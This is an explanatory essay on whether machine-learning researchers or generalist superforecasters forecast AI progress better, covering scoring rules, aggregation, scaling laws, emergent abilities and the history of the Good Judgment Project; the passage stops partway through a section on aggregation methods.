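# Machine-learning researchers or generalist forecasters: who should forecast AI progress?

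## The proposal and what it claims

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating what AI systems will be able to do and when, usually as a probability or a date. Governments, charitable foundations and research institutes use these estimates to decide how much to spend on safety research, which rules to write and how soon to act. When a quantity has followed a steady curve for years, a forecaster can extend the curve with little judgement. Many questions have no such curve, such as whether AI systems will run whole research projects without supervision by 2028, or whether a legislature will license large training runs. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools uses the term "judgmental forecasting" for cases like these, where neither a statistical model nor an extended trend yields the answer directly and somebody has to make a judgement call. An organisation that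 wants such forecasts must choose whom to ask.

One candidate is the generalist forecaster, who forecasts across many subjects and claims skill in forecasting itself. The best-known generalists are the superforecasters, a title the Good Judgment Project gave each year to the most accurate 2% of its participants. The project was a research team that competed in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament in the early 2010s. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, superforecasters typically stayed in the top 2% the following year, which would be unlikely by luck alone.

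The other candidate is the domain expert, someone with professional knowledge of the field in question. For AI, the obvious expert is the machine-learning researcher, who builds, trains or studies machine-learning systems for a living. Studies define "AI expert" differently, and often include economists and policy analysts. Expertise is also narrower than job titles suggest, so someone who trains image models may know very little about the supply of chips.

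### Arb's case for asking researchers

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (March 2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed all the studies they could find that compared skilled forecasters with subject experts. They run Arb Research, a consultancy, and Yagudin also helps lead a group of successful generalist forecasters, so the doubts about generalists came partly from a generalist. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the work, which took 2.1 person-weeks. In February 2026 it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund.

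Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. But they questioned the claim, popular at the time, that skilled generalists beat experts in the experts' own fields. Few studies had tested it, and those had serious flaws. For AI, they suggested, with 40% confidence, looking to "competent ML pros who are excited about forecasting".

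Leech and Yagudin gave three reasons, one of which is about knowledge. Part of forecasting AI is forecasting scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as its computing power, data or size grows. Another part is forecasting emergent capabilities, which are abilities that are near zero in smaller models and appear quickly in larger ones. They argue that people need to understand these things to predict them, and that this takes some expertise in machine learning.

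Their next reason is that nobody had clearly shown that generalists outperform experts in a "legible" domain, roughly one where outsiders can check who was right. This removes a reason to default to generalists, but it gives no reason to think researchers would do better, since nobody had shown that either.

The last reason is practical. In the reviewers' experience, machine-learning researchers tend to dislike forecasting proposals, and they might dislike them less if the proposals recruited researchers. Leech and Yagudin add that anyone who ran such a scheme would pick the good forecasters by their performance anyway. The scheme therefore doesn't require trusting the typical researcher's forecasts. It needs only a minority of researchers who forecast well and a way to identify them. The reviewers thought this feasible partly because they suspected, with even less confidence, that the bar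 for joining the top forecasters was not very high.

All this is thin evidence about AI. The passage on AI makes three short points and cites no study in which researchers and generalists forecast AI side by side. Leech and Yagudin call it "heavily limited by lack of data". It is best read as a hypothesis supported by an argument, and testing it requires a way to score forecasts.

### How to score a forecast

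Forecasts can be scored only once a question is resolved, meaning its answer is known. The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while one who gave it 30% scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, about twelve times as high. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that score is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. A person's track record is their average score over many resolved questions.

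Squaring the gap has a purpose. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q. The expected score is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term vanishes only when q equals p, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. No skill at judging p can remove the other term, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and under 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. A perfect forecaster of hard questions will therefore score worse than a mediocre forecaster of easy ones. Leech and Yagudin discount the very low average score of one prediction market (an exchange where people bet on events) for this reason. Without luck, the market could have got that score only if its typical price was below 4% or above 96%, so they suspect easy questions and some luck.

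Coefficient Giving explains that a proper score rewards both calibration and informativeness. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% occur. Informativeness means giving high probabilities to the particular events that occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated but barely informative. Suppose the best AI system passed 90% within two years on seven of the last ten comparable benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which AI systems are scored). That 70% frequency is a base rate, and it is a sensible starting point for the next benchmark. A forecaster who says 70% every time will be well calibrated if the pattern holds, and will score 0.21 on average. A forecaster who can tell on which benchmarks a system will pass 90% in that time could score close to zero. Researchers' hoped-for advantage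 is being able to make this distinction, while generalists' is remembering to look up the base rate and departing from it only with good reason.

### Why a crowd will beat its own members

Most published forecasts combine many people's probabilities into one, using an average, a median, a weighting or a market. This step, called aggregation, improves scores even when nobody in the group has any special skill, so it has confused the comparison between generalists and experts more than anything else has.

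If five people forecast an event at 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.49, which average about 0.18. The average of their forecasts, 64%, scores 0.13, which is lower and therefore better. For any set of forecasts and either outcome, the average of the individual scores equals the score of the average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how much the people disagree. The average forecast therefore always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average, and its advantage grows with their disagreement.

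Suppose a study pools the forecasts of five generalists but evaluates experts individually, and everyone in both groups has exactly the ability just described. The generalists will appear about a quarter more accurate, entirely because their forecasts were pooled. More elaborate aggregation widens the gap, for example by giving more weight to people with good records and then pushing the combined forecast towards 0 or 1.

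This problem arose in the best-known comparison with US intelligence analysts. Leech and Yagudin note that the Good Judgment Project's best aggregation method beat the analysts, but the forecaster average did notably worse than the analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's methods, have since written that they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in that study. A fair test compares crowds of about the same size, or one person with another.

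Crowd size is only one of the things to hold equal. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a follow-up essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Leech and Yagudin complain that studies often fail to check whether both groups answered the same questions and updated their forecasts equally often. The formula above shows why the questions matter, and updating matters because a forecast gets easier as the deadline approaches. A hobbyist who revises every morning will outscore a professor who answered once in the spring, even though the professor may be the better judge.

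### Adding researchers or replacing generalists

Leech and Yagudin make their suggestion in a weaker and a stronger form. Their list of conclusions says it might be better to "broaden focus" from generalists to machine-learning professionals, while their passage on AI proposes "moving from generalist forecasters to competent ML practitioners/researchers". Under the first version, a funder would add researchers to the existing pool of generalists rather than replace them. The two policies need different evidence, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose two events, A and B, both happen, and the groups had forecast them as follows:

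| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalists | 90% | 40% | 0.185 |
| Researchers | 30% | 90% | 0.250 |
| Average of the two | 60% | 65% | 0.141 |

The researchers are worse than the generalists here, but adding them still improves the result because the two groups make different errors. A funder with these numbers should broaden the pool rather than replace it. A finding that mixed panels do best therefore supports the weaker version of Arb's idea but not the stronger one. To justify the stronger version, somebody would have to show that researchers beat generalists under fair conditions, and by enough that the generalists' forecasts add nothing worth paying for.

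The 40% applies to the weaker version, which makes it more modest than it first looks. Taken literally, it means Leech and Yagudin thought the advice more likely wrong than right. But the sentence already contains a "might", so it is hard to tell exactly what the 40% is a probability of, and they gave no test for later judging it true or false. Still, a 40% chance is plenty to justify a trial if recruiting some researchers and scoring them costs little compared with the value of better forecasts. It would be a poor basis for dismissing a panel with a good record.

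### What the evidence has to settle

Four years on, one survey of the field treats the question as open. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, review methods for predicting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They write that AI researchers have domain expertise but lack forecasting expertise, that the reverse is true of superforecasters, and that there is "no empirical basis for weighting them".

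That verdict deserves less weight than its source might suggest. The only support Sarma and colleagues cite for it is a popular 2015 book on superforecasting, which predates all the panels in which both groups have forecast AI. They also state that their report is not a systematic review and that language models wrote most of the first draft, which the human authors then checked and revised. Their better argument is that nobody has a score for predicting AGI, because it has not arrived. This is true, but it does not apply to nearer-term questions about benchmarks, training runs or company revenues, many of which have resolved. They also assume that experts cannot forecast and that forecasters lack expertise, which leaves out the person Arb had in mind, the researcher who can do both.

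Comparing the two groups' accuracy therefore makes sense only for a specified kind of question. Researchers might be better at forecasting next year's benchmark scores and worse at forecasting how a parliament will respond to them. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions may not be on distant, vague ones, and funders often most want answers to the distant ones. Even if the groups were equally accurate, they would not be interchangeable. In the IFP essay, Leech and Yagudin assume that experts have less time than generalists to make and update forecasts, which matters to anyone with hundreds of questions to ask.

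Accurate experts are also hard to identify. Leech and Yagudin point out that forecasters are judged by public track records, whereas experts gain their standing from publications and institutional posts, which are weak evidence of how well they predict. A policymaker may therefore do better with forecasters even in a field where the best expert would beat the average forecaster, because the choice in practice is between the best forecaster and an average expert. Leech and Yagudin make an exception for extremely technical subjects such as research mathematics, where outsiders may not even understand the question. They also concede that existing research provides little evidence on how top experts compare with top forecasters. Arb's proposal depends on that comparison, and on whether a funder can identify the good forecasters among researchers before it needs their forecasts.

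## Why forecasting AI might need technical understanding, and why it might not

Leech and Yagudin write that an AI forecaster has to understand scaling laws and emergent capabilities. Scaling laws are easy to use once someone has fitted them, but they are little help in predicting the events that most forecasting questions cover. Emergent capabilities are closer to those events, and researchers have had mixed success at predicting them.

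### What a scaling law predicts

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. The model's loss measures how badly it does this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, averaged over a great deal of text, so lower is better. Loss falls as developers spend more computing power on training (usually called compute), along a curve of the form

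L(C) = L0 + A·C^(−a).

Here C is compute, L0 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gives this formula, with different symbols, as one of the common forms.

Suppose the floor L0 is 1.7, the exponent a is 0.05 and today's model has a loss of 2.1, which is 0.4 above the floor. Using 100 times as much compute multiplies that excess by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79. This leaves an excess of about 0.32, so the total loss falls from 2.10 to 2.02. Halving the excess would take about a million times as much compute.

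Anyone with a calculator can do this sum, but the fitted curve is not always very accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) scored forecasts of the loss in Marin, a large training run conducted in public. Marin's own scaling law, fitted to smaller runs, missed by 0.058 on average over 14 later measurements, the last of which was 2.25. A general-purpose statistical predictor missed by 0.079 on average when it was given only the smaller runs, and by 0.022 when it was also given five early measurements from the large run. In a closed laboratory, only the staff see such early measurements, so an insider forecasting a run like this would have an advantage, which would come more from access to the numbers than from understanding them. The run crashed before it was 15% complete, so the forecasts of its final loss remain untested.

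### From loss to tasks

Few forecasting questions ask about loss. They ask whether a system will pass an exam or fix a fault in a program, and the formula has no term for either. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the system must get all of them right, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance of finishing is then the chance of getting one step right, raised to the twentieth power:

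| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | about 0.0001% |
| 80% | about 1% |
| 90% | about 12% |
| 98% | about 67% |

Someone who watched only the right-hand column would see the system go from almost always failing the task to usually succeeding. To predict that change, a forecaster must know how much a fall in loss improves accuracy on each step, how many steps the real task has, and whether the system can notice and fix its own mistakes. This is the best reason to think that technical knowledge matters.

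### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues named sudden gains of this kind "emergent abilities". *Emergence* (2025) quotes a passage describing the typical case, in which models do no better than guessing up to a certain size and much better beyond it. If such jumps are real, forecasters can't predict what large models will do from the results of small ones, and those who extend past scores will miss the jumps.

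Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the jumps could come from how researchers measured performance. In the 20-step task, the score leaps if the examiner gives credit only for a complete solution, but climbs steadily if the examiner marks each step. Using too few test questions has a similar effect, because a 50-question test can't distinguish a model that gets 0.1% of answers right from one that gets none right. On this view, a forecaster can anticipate the ability by choosing a finer measure.

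Later experiments support parts of both positions. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On some tasks, models of the same size fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had failed. The share of models in each group changed smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see either a jump in performance or a gentle slope, depending on the seeds. Jumps could appear even with continuous measures of loss, so the choice of measure can't fully explain them.

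*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found a likely mechanism for the abrupt appearance of abilities in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using ten random seeds at each size. The abilities appeared when a model learned which earlier words to draw on for the task, and the timing was partly random. These models are tiny by current standards, and the result may not carry over to larger ones. If it does, even someone who understands the architecture thoroughly can only give a probability that the next model will have a given ability.

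*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes such abilities as hard to predict by simply extrapolating from smaller models. But Ruan and colleagues had already found exceptions. When they plotted many more models, several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the team could predict the upper part of the curve from weak models alone. An ability can therefore look emergent because researchers have tested too few models.

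### How well researchers predict benchmark scores

A developer who is about to pay for a large training run wants to know how the model will score, so researchers have worked hard on this problem. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models, using less than 1% of the compute that went into two larger ones, and predicted the larger models' scores on eight multiple-choice tests. They used size and training data to predict the loss on the correct answers, and then an S-shaped curve to turn that loss into a percentage of questions right. These are some of the results for the larger target, which has 13 billion parameters:

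| Test | Predicted score | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 |

On four tests, the predictions for both models were within about two points of the actual scores, and on the other four they missed by 6.9 points on average. Bhagia and colleagues had left out two other tests because the small models' scores did not rise steadily with size, so the method would probably do worse on tests picked at random.

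One HellaSwag question shows why scores are harder to predict than loss. A woman is outdoors with a bucket and a dog, which is running around to avoid a bath. The model must choose what she does next: rinse the bucket with soap and blow-dry the dog's head, use a hose to keep it from getting soapy, wet the dog, which then runs off again, or climb into a bathtub with it. The third option is marked correct.

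Suppose a small model gives the correct ending a probability of two in a million and the bathtub ending one in a million, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct ending four in a million and the bathtub ending five, so it gets the question wrong even though it is better at predicting the correct text. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies such changes in the probability of wrong answers as a major reason benchmark scores are hard to predict. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the wrong answers, only about 40% of questions passed the same threshold, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened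 the link further. Forecasters would therefore need to predict how much probability models will give the wrong answers, in addition to having a scaling law for the correct ones.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear pattern. Small differences in procedure also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one research group's models followed a clean scaling law while another group's did not, although the groups shared several training texts. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may overcome these problems.

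Some newer techniques do better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, without predicting loss first. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the score histories of public models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-curve. This somewhat weakens the argument that forecasting AI needs technical understanding, because the best predictor in that comparison contains no theory of why scores rise. It learned from many past curves, as a good generalist would.

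The study closest to a forecaster's needs is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026). They asked what score a model can reach with a given amount of compute, after the further training that developers now apply to a raw model. For each of six tests, they fitted a curve that 98% of existing models fell below, then checked how many models from the following months also fell below it. On four tests, the share stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models repeatedly scored above the curve. These checks covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had used, so they show that the relationship lasted from one period to the next, but not whether it extends to larger models. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of only 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the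 curve.

### What a researcher may know

Researchers' formulas are useful on some tests and poor on others. A good researcher may still know which tests the formulas work on, and may know other things that the published scores don't show.

Technical understanding may help a forecaster judge the quality of a test. In the HellaSwag question, the bathtub is an odd choice but a possible one. If 5% of a test's questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, a system that made no mistakes would score about 95%, and a forecast of 98% would imply that the system had learned the test's errors. Someone who has read a few hundred of the questions may know roughly what a system that made no mistakes would score, whereas a generalist who has seen only the leaderboard will probably assume that it is 100%.

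Contamination has the opposite effect. Test questions leak into training data, so a model can score well from memory. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected contamination when one family of models did not fit the pattern of the others. But it is hard to prove, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that it had raised leading models' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition.

Another technical issue is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. An examiner can put the dog question to a model by listing the four endings and asking for a letter, or by checking to which ending the model assigns the highest probability. Bhagia and colleagues note that models can't handle the letter format until they have several billion parameters, while the probability format tracks progress in much smaller ones. An outsider who saw small models score 25% on the letter version, the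 same as guessing, might conclude that they had learned nothing about dogs and baths. Further training makes a similar difference. Zhang and colleagues found that raw models scored far below the attainable level on mathematics and on following instructions, but close to it on a test of knowledge. The same raw score therefore leaves more room for improvement on some tests than on others.

Researchers may also know which methods are about to be scaled up. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the attainable score without more compute. They don't identify why mathematics scores kept rising, but someone who knew that laboratories were preparing to spend heavily on training models to solve mathematics problems would have had good reason to doubt the old curve.

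Most researchers lack this last kind of knowledge about other people's laboratories. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited a sample of published records and found no training compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute figure and a "time horizon", the research organisation METR's measure of the length of task an AI system can complete half the time. Costa works alone and his sample did not cover every system, but the gap is large. A university professor who studies neural networks lacks the same numbers as a generalist. An employee of the laboratory that built a system has them but may not be free to use them in a public forecast. Arb's phrase "competent ML pros" covers both the professor and the employee, although they can contribute quite different things to a forecast.

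### What generalists can do without it

Much of a researcher's knowledge is also available to anyone who reads. Ruan and colleagues took published scores from 77 models on common tests, without training any models themselves, and found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation, and one factor alone for nearly 80%. They used such scores to predict how GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, after fitting their formula only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. They didn't need to know how much compute OpenAI had used. Devising the method took expertise, but a careful generalist could apply it from the paper. Generalists can also learn which of a test's questions are faulty once somebody has published a list. On questions with a long public record, researchers' advantage may therefore last only until they publish, and extending the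 trend may be enough. On one panel, doing so beat individual forecasters.

Insiders can also be misled by what they know. A researcher who has watched a method work on small models has vivid evidence that it will work on large ones. A generalist would ask how many of the last 20 methods that worked on small models made any difference at scale. If the answer is four, 20% is a better starting point than the researcher's enthusiasm. Researchers can ask the same question, and some do, but daily contact with the details may make it easier to forget. Direct tests of how well researchers predict the results of single experiments bear on how serious this problem is.

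Many of the questions that matter to governments aren't mainly technical. Forecasting whether a third of hospitals will use AI for diagnosis by 2029 requires knowing about procurement, liability and how slowly hospitals replaced earlier equipment. Forecasting whether a legislature will require licenses for large training runs means estimating how many members support the bill and whether there is time to pass it. Someone who designs training algorithms has no obvious advantage on either question, and may do worse on the second than a generalist who has followed a dozen similar bills.

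### Information against noise

The two sides of this argument are about different sources of error. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to separate them. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the extent to which a person's forecasts vary with what happens. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to what happens.

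They illustrate the difference with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Ann sees neither toss, so she always says 25%, and her average Brier score is 0.1875 (lower is better). Ben sees the first toss. He says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and averages 0.125. Cara also sees one of the two tosses, but she mistakes the toss of an unrelated coin for the other. She says 100% when both coins she sees show heads and 0% otherwise. Although Cara has as much relevant information as Ben, her average score is 0.25, which is worse than Ann's.

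If information is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, and noise is whatever remains of the forecasts' variance, it follows that

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + bias² + noise − information,

where p is the event's base rate. For Cara this gives 0.1875 + 0 + 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.25. An expert will therefore beat a generalist only if the expert's extra information is worth more than any extra noise and bias. This is the trade at the centre of Arb's proposal. Technical knowledge should add information, but a researcher who has never practised turning hunches into probabilities may add noise along with it.

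Satopää and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this model to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, made 30 days before each question closed. They estimated how far each component reduced the Brier score of a comparison group, as a percentage of that group's score:

| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |
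| Superforecasters against trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Trained against untrained individuals | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

About half of the superforecasters' advantage came from less noise, and less than a fifth came from more information. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters succeed more through discipline than through unusually sharp readings of the news. If so, their skill should carry over fairly well to AI questions, since consistency is useful on any subject. But it also means they have no special way of learning what a laboratory is about to do.

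These estimates can't show that information matters little in forecasting AI. The agency that ran the tournament wanted to measure general forecasting ability, so it chose questions on which specialised knowledge would help as little as possible. The comparison groups were made up of other volunteers and included no panel of experts. The project picked superforecasters for their low scores, which very noisy forecasters could not have achieved. Superforecasters also had much more information than the untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32, on a scale where 1 means perfect foresight), although it contributed less to their scores than low noise did.

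The bottom row of the table is more encouraging for Arb. The training, a probability tutorial that the project assigned at random, reduced noise but added no information. That seems to be what an expert new to forecasting needs, although the gain was only about a quarter of the superforecasters' advantage in noise over the same kind of forecaster. Averaging helps in the same way. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that a simple average improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. A funder could therefore remove much of the noise by averaging the forecasts of a dozen well-informed but erratic researchers, but averaging the forecasts of a dozen generalists would not add a technical fact they had all missed.

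Averaging researchers' forecasts won't remove a bias that they all share. If most researchers overestimate the speed of progress because they spend their days on the projects that are going well, the average of a hundred forecasts will be too high as well, and it will look like a consensus. The case for relying on researchers is strongest when they have valuable information and their errors fall in different directions.

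### Whether to defer to superforecasters

People who work on AI safety have argued about this online, usually in terms of deference, meaning adopting someone's probability without being able to check their reasoning. One critic of deferring to superforecasters on AI accepts four general reasons to defer to someone: a strong record in the same field, membership of a profession that selects hard for being right (as mathematics does), arguments that hold up on inspection, or greatly superior intelligence combined with honesty. He thinks superforecasters meet none of these on AI. In his view they have badly underestimated progress on benchmarks, and those he has talked to were sensible but didn't know much about the subject. A former employee of a forecasting platform reports that many had not come across the main arguments for expecting AI to transform society, and were not curious about them.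 These are personal impressions, not findings from a systematic sample, but the claim about benchmarks can be tested against resolved questions.

A defender of superforecasters replies that the important questions combine technical progress, regulation and the spread of technology through an economy, and that nobody has a proven record on all of them together. A researcher who has been right about benchmarks deserves trust on that subject, but much less on how AI will change the world. Another participant argues that a forecast that AI will kill everyone is partly a forecast about how a conflict between people and machines would end, and that building language models teaches people little about conflict. The defender also rejects the common conclusion that people who can't find a reliable expert should trust their own opinion. If the subject is so hard that experts can't be trusted on it,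 an amateur's reasoning probably deserves less trust too.

The sharpest disagreement is over what counts as a good argument. The defender says the critic's argument is circular, because it dismisses superforecasters' reasoning about AI by relying on views of AI that they reject. The critic admits that he relies on his own views, but says anyone assessing an argument has to. He also says he would use base rates, but thinks superforecasters have chosen the wrong one. They compare AI to earlier new technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, while he compares it to the arrival of a more intelligent species.

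A forecast of AI progress depends mostly on which past cases the forecaster compares AI to, and a good record on benchmark questions does little to show that someone has chosen those cases well. A forecaster can test a base rate for benchmark scores against dozens of past benchmarks. But there is no set of past cases in which people built something more intelligent than themselves, so neither researchers nor superforecasters have a track record on that question.

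## Where the generalists' reputation comes from

The belief that generalists beat experts comes mainly from two research programmes on politics and economics that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead. He reported the first in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The second, the Good Judgment Project, produced the superforecasters. Neither programme compared superforecasters with specialists answering questions in their own field, though people often cite both as proof that skilled amateurs outdo specialists.

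### Tetlock's experts and "dilettantes"

Over almost 20 years, Tetlock collected predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) puts the total at about 29,000. The *Journal of Accountancy* put it at 82,361, probably because it counted each possible answer separately.

A typical question had three possible answers. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the examples of whether a government would lose, retain or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The experts rated each answer's likelihood from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. A chimpanzee choosing answers by throwing darts would in effect give each one a one-third chance. In a passage quoted by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, Tetlock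 placed human forecasters "distressingly closer to the chimp than to the formal statistical models".

The experts may still have had real knowledge. Tetlock gave overconfidence as his major finding in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, and overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of knowledge in a forecaster's score. Suppose an expert is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions but claims to be 90% sure every time. The expert's average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who always answers 50%. Saying 70% each time would have improved the score to 0.21.

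The idea that amateurs match experts comes from another of Tetlock's results, that specialists did no better than people he called "dilettantes". Leech checked the book after publishing Arb's review and found that the dilettantes were experts with doctorates forecasting outside their precise area. A scholar of Polish politics would count as a specialist on Poland and a dilettante on Nigeria. Tetlock doesn't define the word until the last appendix, which may be why so many readers, including Leech, thought the result was about gifted generalists. The study also included undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts.

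General training therefore seems to have helped a great deal, while further specialisation added little. In AI forecasting, a dilettante in Tetlock's sense might be a researcher who trains language models and forecasts progress in robotics. Tetlock's result is a reason not to insist on the exact specialist for each question, but it gives no reason to prefer someone without technical training. Yagudin thought the book didn't suit Arb's review because nobody had yet identified skilled amateurs to compare with the experts. According to CXO Advisory's summary, though, people who forecast well in their own area also tended to forecast well outside it, which helps the generalists' case.

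### How the project found superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament between five research teams. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that it attracted more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions. One early question, quoted in *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, was who would be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012. Most questions were about events between a month and a year away, and AI Impacts reports that the organisers looked for questions where a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%.

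The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler estimate that it was between 35% and 72% more accurate than the other four teams. Mellers and colleagues (2014) also randomly assigned the project's volunteers to conditions that tested the effects of training, teamwork and "tracking" (grouping the best forecasters together).

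At the end of the first year, the project put its top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. Their scores the next year would help show whether they were skilled or had just been lucky. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about 11 of them will get nine or more right, and on the next ten tosses those 11 will average five. Lucky forecasters should fall back in the same way, which statisticians call regression toward the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not fall back in either of the following two years and stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics.

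Some of that persistence came from working in elite teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of these teams were more likely than others to share news and question their teammates. Mellers and colleagues describe superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". But teamwork can't be the whole explanation. In a separate analysis of more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found that differences in skill between individuals were surprisingly consistent over two years.

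These volunteers were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so they were not a representative sample of the public. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* mentions a plumber and a professor of mathematics among the superforecasters. In this research, "generalist" means someone the project chose for accuracy, regardless of profession, so the term includes experts in some fields.

### The 30% claim

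The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified information. It first appeared in November 2013 in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who wrote that the project's top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts". Even this first version compares the project's best forecasters with the average analyst.

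The study that people usually cite for this claim came later. In an unpublished 2015 paper, Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the project with a prediction market for intelligence analysts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The analysts' market had an average error of 0.23, and the project's best method had an average error of 0.15, about 35% lower. Ignatius can't have relied on the full results, because fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when his column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wonder whether he had seen figures from the previous year, but don't know.

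That best method drew on everyone who gave the project probabilities directly rather than by trading, which meant thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. After an argument in the comments on Arb's review, Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters, and Leech and Yagudin corrected their wording. Members of the project had already repeated the mistake in a 2017 journal article, and Good Judgment admits that its website had added to the confusion. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, still lists the claim in its summary of Good Judgment's record.

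### How much the aggregation method did

The winning method, All Surveys Logit, combined recent forecasts from selected volunteers, giving more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological test results. It then "extremised" the combined forecast by pushing it towards 0 or 1.

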